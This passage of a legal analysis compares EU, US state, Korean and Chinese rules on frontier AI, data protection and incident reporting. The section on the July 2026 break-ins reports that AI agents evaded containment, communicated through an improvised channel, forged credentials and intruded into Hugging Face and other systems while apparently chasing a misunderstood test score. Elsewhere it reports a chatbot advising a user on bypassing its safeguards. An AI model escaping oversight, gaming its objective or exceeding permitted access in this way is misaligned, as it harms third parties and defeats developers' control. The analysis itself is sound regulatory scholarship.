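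Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but it still has to comply with the Act. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories benefit from a presumption of conformity. Under the European Commission's text, however, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Article 55 gives that presumption only to providers that follow harmonised standards.

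### SB 53's published framework and whistleblower rules

SB 53 relies more on publication than on supervision. A large frontier developer's safety framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain its reasons.

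Developers must publish the transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state the model's intended uses and restrictions and give people a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify what they remove.

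Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. They matter because a model can cause harm during testing, before any transparency report is due, as the agents' case shows.

The Code requires a signatory to stop if the risk is unacceptable, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its approach and then follow it. This difference is clearest for outside assessment, where SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach to using third parties in its framework but not to hire any. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have introduced a requirement involving AI auditors from 2030, but the enacted law does not require audits.

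A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large one also may not misrepresent how it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Civil penalties apply only to large developers.

Employees may be best placed to notice such a misstatement. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

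An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These protections are strong, but they cover few employees. A software engineer who happens to see a dangerous test result may not be covered and may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

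### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a different kind of law from California's, but amendments brought it close to California's. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She objected that the bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", and had already agreed changes with the legislature when she signed the bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

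New York's amendments to the RAISE Act replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and sharply reduced the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

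The most important remaining difference may be who can change the requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules under RAISE and to enforce it. California's Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations, starting in 2027, on whether the legislature should update the definitions of frontier models and developers. New York could therefore make its requirements more detailed without passing another statute.

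Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and also taking effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit can reveal whether a company follows its own framework even if no employee comes forward. It will reveal more about danger if the auditors also examine the framework's quality.

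South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU AI Act, it covers many uses of AI as well as the largest models. Article 32 requires companies whose systems exceed a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as in California, so the model in the example would be below it.

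### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The state laws could still lose their force. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. His administration has also promoted a comprehensive federal law to replace differing state rules.

An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws in court or pressure the states, but it cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override state laws with a federal law (pre-emption), and a court could strike them down if they conflict with federal law or the Constitution. As of November 2026, the order had not stopped the states. SB 53 was in force and New York had opened registration for large developers under RAISE, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

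SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. It also overrides rules on catastrophic risk that Californian cities and counties have adopted for frontier developers since the start of 2025. Developers understandably want a single set of rules, especially when New York and California set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. But if a federal law only removed the state duties, the public would have only the information that companies chose to publish.

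### What an injured person does not get

None of the duties on systemic or catastrophic risk gives an injured person a right to compensation, even if the developer skipped an evaluation that would have revealed the danger. These duties also don't cover most harms to individual users. The teenager's parents might find nothing on self-harm in the developer's safety framework, because the company only had to consider weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control. In Europe, the report on the model might discuss manipulation, but it goes to the AI Office, not to the parents. If the chatbot runs on a smaller model, the developer may never have had to assess severe risks.

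California's legislators deliberately left a gap in SB 53's coverage of harmful models from smaller companies. In their findings, included in AGORA's copy of the bill, they acknowledge that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation. SB 53 preserves all rights and remedies under existing law, so a developer that has complied with all its duties under SB 53 can still face a claim for negligence or a defective product.

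## Applying both laws to the same model

A developer can carry out every test that the AI Act requires and still break the GDPR, for example by training a model on scraped posts without a legal basis. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves data protection law intact, and the 2026 amendments kept that rule. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies whenever a company processes personal data in connection with the Act. A developer that has a sound legal basis for its training data must still carry out the tests that the Act requires.

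Article 2(7) makes two narrow exceptions. Article 4a lets companies use special category data to detect and correct bias, and Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Regulators also cannot impose GDPR fines on a company in a sandbox if a data protection authority helped supervise the system and the company followed that authority's guidance in good faith. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) mentions this rule.

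### One release, up to three assessments

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in the EU that runs on the developer's own model, which counts as having systemic risk. A software firm builds the model into a tool that helps welfare offices decide who qualifies for benefits, and a city council buys the tool. The two laws can then require three kinds of written assessment.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Systemic risk assessment |
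|---|---|---|---|
| Source | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 | AI Act, Article 55 |
| Who writes it | Each controller: the developer for training and for its chatbot, the city for its own use | The city, as deployer | The developer, as provider of the model |
| When | Before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | Before first use of certain high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 | Throughout the model's life |
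| Which harm counts | Harm to individuals from the processing | Harm to the people the tool is likely to affect | Harm that can spread at scale |
| Who receives it | The data protection authority, on request or if the risk remains high | The national market surveillance authority | The AI Office |

Few companies will need a fundamental rights impact assessment, because Article 27 requires it only for certain high-risk uses, and only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. The city needs one for its welfare tool, but the developer does not need one to release the chatbot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, postponed the duties for the group of high-risk uses that includes the city's tool to December 2027 because technical standards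 and national authorities were not ready.

The amended Article 27 lets the city refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy the relevant parts into its fundamental rights impact assessment. The EDPB may go further and accept one document for both purposes, according to *A view from Brussels*, Roccia's report on a privacy conference in Dublin. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said at the conference that anyone who needs a fundamental rights assessment most likely needs a data protection assessment too, but that the reverse is not always true.

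The city can use the same description of the applicants, their data and the security measures in both assessments. Each law also has requirements the other lacks. The GDPR requires the city to show that the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and Article 27 of the AI Act requires it to state how long and how often it will use the tool, who will oversee it, and what it will do if something goes wrong. Even if the city keeps an applicant's data secure, the tool may wrongly refuse her and leave her unable to pay her rent.

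The developer can use some of the same evidence in its data protection and systemic risk assessments. Tests of whether anyone can extract training data belong in the data protection assessment, but may also reveal security weaknesses relevant to systemic risk. Measures against theft of the weights are relevant to both. The conclusions must be separate, because a model that reveals one man's depression may harm him badly without posing any systemic risk, and a model may help someone build a biological weapon without processing anyone's personal data. The developer would do best to keep one technical file and write two assessments from it, especially as the systemic risk assessment may describe dangerous capabilities in detail that a data protection authority has no reason to see.

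### Notices for users and a summary for the public

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and users of deepfake tools have had to label the results, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AI-generated content must also carry machine-readable marks, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add them.

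Users cannot learn what a company does with their messages from a label identifying its chatbot as AI. Under the GDPR, the developer must explain why it processes their data, on what legal basis, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that Canadian regulators found many ChatGPT users did not know OpenAI was collecting their data for training. OpenAI agreed to add a notice for people who use ChatGPT without signing in, explaining that their chats can be used for training and advising them not to share sensitive information.

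The AI Act's public summary of training content is closer to what the GDPR requires. Roccia quotes Pažereckaitė as saying that complying with the AI Act's transparency rules can help a company meet some of the GDPR's general accountability requirements. Stephan Geering, privacy officer at the education company Blackboard, replied that transparency under the GDPR exists so that people can exercise their rights. Both points hold. The developer can use the same inventory of sources for the summary and for the notice it owes to people whose posts it scraped, but the summary cannot replace the notice because it does not have to explain the legal basis or how to object.

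### Reading conversations to prevent violence

The laws conflict more seriously over what a developer should do with users' conversations. In their slides for the Dublin conference, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia list data minimisation as a source of tension. This GDPR principle lets a company process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. But to detect dangerous use, a developer needs software to scan conversations, staff to read the suspicious ones, and records that go back far enough to show a pattern. In the amendments' recitals, the legislators suggest that providers of image tools could track and report misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law", but do not explain how.

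On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over concerning behaviour but had not told the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Engadget reports that the account had contained warnings of real-world violence. Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

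British Columbia's privacy commissioner had reached no conclusion about the case by the end of October. The commissioner's office asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI is challenging that order in court. The investigation examines whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in its answers, including whether those answers could influence behaviour, while public debate focused mainly on whether OpenAI should have called the police.

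The four Canadian regulators' findings against OpenAI in May 2026 came from a separate investigation, which began in 2023 and concerned early models. According to BetaKit, British Columbia and Alberta consider the matter unresolved, and Quebec considers the question of consent unresolved. The federal regulator's *Backgrounder* on the joint investigation attributes the different outcomes to differences between the four laws. The regulators also found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data, and the company promised a formal retention policy. In the same year, OpenAI faced criticism both for keeping data without clear limits and for not acting on data it had.

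These criticisms are compatible. OpenAI had identified the account about eight months before the attack, so it had to decide whether to tell the police what it already knew. It did not need to collect more data to warn them.

In the EU, the GDPR would not necessarily have prevented a warning. Recital 50 treats reporting a threat to public security, in an individual case, as a legitimate interest of the company. But the CJEU held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on legitimate interest to process data in order to share it with law enforcement, because that purpose is unrelated to its business. The company needs a legal obligation instead. Processing messages about a user's mental health also requires an exception under Article 9, and the exception for protecting life applies only if the person is incapable of giving consent.

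Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. A clear reporting duty with a defined threshold would help developers more than a general instruction to balance safety and privacy.

The threshold matters because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches all 100, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, also flags about 10,000 people who would not hurt anyone. About 99% of the flags are wrong. If the developer reported every flagged user to the police, officers would visit thousands of novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress, and some users would stop confiding in the chatbot or anyone else.

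A developer can reduce the conflict by having software scan conversations and letting staff read only those it flags. The developer can delete the rest early and keep flagged ones longer, with restricted access. Its data protection impact assessment should explain these choices and set out when staff contact the police. Engadget reports that after the shooting, OpenAI agreed to work more closely with Canadian law enforcement and health agencies.

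Stored conversations can also become public. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the province, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge called the reference vague and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest. She allowed redactions of material such as advice on making explosives. The ruling concerns access to court records, so it does not decide how long a developer should keep conversations or when it should report them.

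### Looking for bias with sensitive data

To find out whether the welfare tool refuses disabled applicants more often than others, the city has to know which applicants are disabled. That is special category data. For bias detection, the original AI Act made an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing such data, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems and to companies that provide or use other AI systems and models. Both the city and the chatbot's developer can now rely on it under these conditions:

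- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough
- the company limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents it
- no other party receives or accesses the data
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
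- its records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data.

For the city and the developer, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Commission had proposed a looser standard of necessity, but the legislators adopted the strict necessity standard that the EDPB and EDPS asked for. The city and the developer still need a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

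Two of the conditions could make the work harder. The ban on access by other parties appears to exclude an independent auditor checking the results against the underlying data. Deletion is difficult if the developer fine-tunes the model on the sensitive data, because the model may memorise some of it. It would be safer to measure the bias with this data and use only other examples to correct the model.

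For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a allows companies to look for bias but does not require them to. A developer worried about its GDPR liability can therefore choose not to investigate. Roccia quotes Geering as saying of the new rules that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

### The ban on intimate images and the Grok inquiries

The AI Act's newest ban directly protects identifiable people. It covers AI systems that create realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Parliament passed the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted them on 29 June. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Legislators took the idea of an identifiable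 person and most of the definition of consent from data protection law.

Providers break the ban if they offer a system intended for such images. They also break it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes. Refusal training, filters and a way to report abuse can count as safeguards. A business that uses an image tool breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such images.

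The legislators acted after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could get Grok to undress people in photographs by typing a short request. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. X restricted some of these functions in January, under pressure from governments.

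Several authorities investigated the Grok deepfakes under different laws. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February into whether X had complied with the GDPR, including whether it processed people's data lawfully and wrote an impact assessment before launching risky features, according to The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority opens investigation into AI-generated deepfakes on Musk's X*. The UK's data protection regulator opened investigations into both X and xAI, and French police searched X's Paris offices, Ziady (2026) reports in *Europe’s privacy watchdog launches ‘large-scale’ probe into Elon Musk’s X*. X denied wrongdoing in the French case. Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion sooner, finding in June that the images violated privacy law, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy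 law*.

The European Commission is investigating X under the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new bans more than it needs to enforce existing law.

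Her criticism of enforcement is fair, but the ban fills gaps. It applies to small apps that the DSA's rules for very large platforms do not cover, and to free and open-source systems, which the AI Act otherwise largely exempts. It also lets a regulator act against an unsafe tool without first finding a victim whose photograph someone has uploaded.

The ban also leaves gaps. It does not cover a realistic picture of a woman in underwear if her intimate parts are covered and she is not shown in sexually explicit activity, so she would have to rely on the GDPR or national law. It also does not apply to a boy who makes a nude image of a classmate for his own amusement, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. He may still have committed a crime, and the amendments preserve national remedies for violations of privacy and dignity.

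### Which regulator acts, and whether a company can be fined twice

In the example, the AI Office supervises the developer's model. The amendments also generally make it the sole supervisor of the chatbot under the AI Act, because the same company provides both. The welfare tool comes from an unrelated firm, so a national market surveillance authority is responsible for it. Data protection authorities supervise the processing of personal data in all three, including any use of sensitive data under Article 4a.

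Under the AI Act, the AI Office also has sole competence over systems embedded in very large platforms, such as Grok in X. The amendments make the platform's DSA risk assessment the starting point for assessing these systems. This makes Vergnolle's finding more serious, because if a platform leaves its chatbot out of the report, regulators start from a document that omits the product they need to examine.

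Sole competence could leave a national authority unable to act if the AI Office does nothing, as the EDPB and EDPS warned in January. The final text partly addresses this by requiring the AI Office, when national authorities ask it to act, to say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. A data protection authority that wants documents written for the AI Act must request them from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The data protection authority can still demand information directly from companies under the GDPR.

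Authorities can fine a company under both laws for separate failures, such as training a model without a legal basis and failing to assess systemic risks. Two fines for the same conduct, such as releasing an image tool without safeguards, are harder to justify. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing someone twice for the same offence. In *bpost* (2022), however, the CJEU accepted two sets of proceedings over the same facts if the laws have different aims, the rules make the duplication foreseeable, and the authorities coordinate and keep the overall penalty proportionate. In the amendments' recitals, the legislators also expect authorities to take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

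The EDPB and the Commission have promised joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. In November 2025 the head of the EDPS expected them in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March the Commission said it would not delay the guidelines until the law was amended (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). But no draft had appeared by mid-June, when Roccia wrote that one could come soon and that the final version might follow by the end of the year. The planned topics include impact assessments, bias detection and the division of responsibility along the supply chain.

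### China's single set of rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover both data protection and AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other authorities issued them for services offered to the public. Article 7 requires providers to train on data from lawful sources and to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

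The measures contain the same tension between privacy and monitoring. Article 11 forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping records that identify users. But under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must warn or suspend the user, or take similar action, and must also keep the relevant records and report the activity to the authorities. A Chinese provider in OpenAI's position would have had clearer instructions, at least if the user's messages were already illegal.

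That clarity has a serious drawback for users. The measures also prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, so the duty to report can apply to political dissent as well as planned violence. "Safety" here largely means controlling content and protecting the state, whereas the AI Act's rules on systemic risk focus on dangerous capabilities. China's Personal Information Protection Law still applies separately from the measures, so providers there also have to comply with two sets of rules.

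## Reporting and investigating a serious incident

When a model causes serious harm or breaks into a computer system, its developer may have to tell several authorities, each with its own deadline and definition of "serious". The first large case came in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the European Commission, but lawyers disagree about which laws required them to report the break-ins to anyone.

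### What a company must report, and to whom

The AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the Code of Practice does, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains that state's deadlines. Lewis Silkin describes the change to the GDPR that the Council proposed in October 2026.

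| Law | What a company must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority, where feasible; "without undue delay" for the people affected |
| GDPR under the Council's proposal (not yet law) | A personal data breach that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | The authority, through a national entry point | 96 hours |
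| AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights |
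| SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined as in SB 53 | New York State | 72 hours |

Under the GDPR, the Code and SB 53, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident. The EDPB treats a controller as aware of a breach once the controller is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore report an incident long after it happened without missing a deadline, although it may be breaching other duties, such as the GDPR's duty to keep data secure.

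The higher threshold in the Council's proposal matters more than the extra day. At present, a company that wrongly classes a serious breach as moderate must still report it to the data protection authority, which can correct the mistake and order the company to tell the people affected. Under the proposal, the company would not have to report that breach, so nobody would check its judgment.

Reports under the Code must also contain more than reports under SB 53. A developer that follows the Code must first give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, its response and any recommendations to the authorities. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. SB 53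 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend its SB 53 report but does not have to, and the public cannot obtain the report under California's public records law.

Most harms from chatbots would not lead to a report under any of these laws. ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was not a personal data breach, because that term requires a breach of security. A company that deliberately trains a model on private messages it already holds has not had a personal data breach either. A teenager's serious self-harm could be a serious incident under the AI Act if the chatbot's model has systemic risk and contributed to the injury. The Code would then give the developer 15 days to report it, or 10 if the teenager died. SB 53 would probably not require a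 report, because it covers a single injury only if the injury results from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights.

### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards and tried to keep the agents off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents got around these controls and exchanged messages through a channel they improvised. Starting on 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

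An internal research model carried out most of the attack. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. A few agents identified the activity as wrong and refused to join in.

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day, notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role on 21 July. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed in late May that agents were using an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the channel.

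The explanation of the agents' motive changed as investigators learned more. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described them as intent on finding solutions to the test. On 26 August it published a fuller account, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation with the research group Redwood Research. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring required more, and in many cases this led them to continue the attack. An authority that received only an early report would have had only the first explanation, which is a good reason for the later updates under the Code.

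Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. KultureGeek reports that Irregular, a company that helped with the tests, had configured them incorrectly, so Claude had real internet access in what should have been a simulation. Claude then used fairly simple methods to enter three organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's tests lacked a barrier like the one OpenAI's agents had defeated.

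### Whether the attack was a personal data breach

Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. When it published its notice, it was still checking whether they had also accessed customers' or partners' data. If any of the accessed data related to identifiable people, there was a personal data breach, even if nobody misused the data.

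Under the GDPR, the duty to report a breach falls on the controller of the compromised data, so Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, might have had to notify a regulator. Hugging Face is an American company, but the GDPR applies to its services for people in the EU. It would have had 72 hours to report once it was reasonably certain that personal data was involved, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Its notice mentions a report to law enforcement but none to a data protection authority. Under the Council's proposal, it might not have to report a similar breach if it replaced the credentials before anyone could use them against their owners.

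OpenAI would have had a duty to report if the agents had reached personal data for which it was the controller. They gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data, but personal data also includes employees' details and names in training text. The agents also got into four accounts on other online services. It is harder to decide whether OpenAI became the controller of any personal data they copied, because a controller determines the purpose of processing and OpenAI had not intended these agents to take anything.

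The GDPR therefore applies to the incident only to the extent that it involved personal data. If the agents had shut down Hugging Face's servers without exposing personal data, destroying it or making it unavailable, the GDPR would not have required a report.

### Whether California's law required a report

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. They also considered New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which define a critical safety incident in the same way. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack.

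The first three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or bodily injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or death or bodily injury from loss of control. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth category requires no injury, but an incident must meet all of its conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accept that the test was probably not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They are less sure about deception, because the agents may simply have used every available means to complete the task. They consider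 the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to prove, because the damage was so limited.

They wrote in July, before OpenAI's August report, which strengthens the case for a duty to report. It describes agents that used forged credentials to gain administrator access, which comes closer to deception than just finding a way out. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. These statements make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the incident did not show an increased catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could still reply that the agents deceived computer systems, not the company, and that a warning about future models does not prove that this incident met the statutory test.

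A developer becomes subject to SB 53 by training a frontier model, so the law covers models that are never released, including the internal research model. The high threshold for harm is the obstacle to requiring a report. New York's shorter deadline will not change that, because its law defines an incident the same way. California could act without a report, and in November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the incident, according to the Los Angeles Times.

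### Whether it was a serious incident under the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules intended to protect fundamental rights.

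A cyberattack is not on this list, although the Code has a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that follows the Code would probably report an attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face. If a developer does not follow the Code, the Commission would have to show that the attack had one of the listed results. That could be serious harm to property, or unlawful access to personal data by the agents, because the GDPR protects a fundamental right. Whether a developer must report an attack under safety regulation can therefore depend on whether the attack also broke data protection law.

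Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. If the five-day period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the company appears to have acted in time, because it briefed the Commission before going public on 21 July. The warning signs from May do not change this, because the attack had not yet happened. They are more relevant to whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk before it continued testing.

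### The exemption for research and testing

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point. OpenAI says its research model was never intended for release, so it could argue that the duty to report did not apply, however much damage the model did.

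The legal text gives this argument considerable support. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reads the exclusion together with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market". The Act defines a provider by the models it places on the market, and placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. An agent that breaks into a server is not supplying anything. The exemption also has a practical reason. Developers need to test dangerous abilities before release to choose suitable safeguards, and they might test less if every failed experiment could lead to a fine.

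In October, a Commission official took the opposite view. According to Punto Informatico, the official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense as policy, because people outside the laboratory are exposed to the model whether or not its developer meant to release it. But it is a weak reading of the law, because the Act applies when a company supplies a model, not whenever a model has effects. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company plans, and OpenAI had planned a closed trial.

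The Commission has better arguments, one of which is that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk in Article 55 also covers a model's development. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI was already a provider because of its other models, but it could reply that the duty concerns the models it has put on the market, not every experiment it runs.

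GPT-5.6 Sol makes that reply less convincing. In July, OpenAI contrasted it with the "pre-release" research model, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards, but under the Code of Practice, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, versions with few or no safeguards generally count as part of the same model when providers assess and reduce systemic risk. On that basis, OpenAI could not take a released model outside the Act by reducing its safeguards for a test. The Code cannot extend the Act, and the Act's definitions prevail. But OpenAI has signed the Code and would find it hard to reject its approach.

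If OpenAI developed the research model from the same training run as a released model, the Commission could also treat the two as versions of one model, because it takes a broad view of a model's lifecycle. OpenAI has disclosed only that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Commission can ask for the missing details.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, reaches a similar conclusion about internal models in general and warns companies not to assume that the Act never covers them. The same distinctions apply to Anthropic. If the Claude models involved were already on sale in the EU, Anthropic would struggle to rely on the exemption, and Irregular's mistake would not remove Anthropic's own duty to reduce risk.

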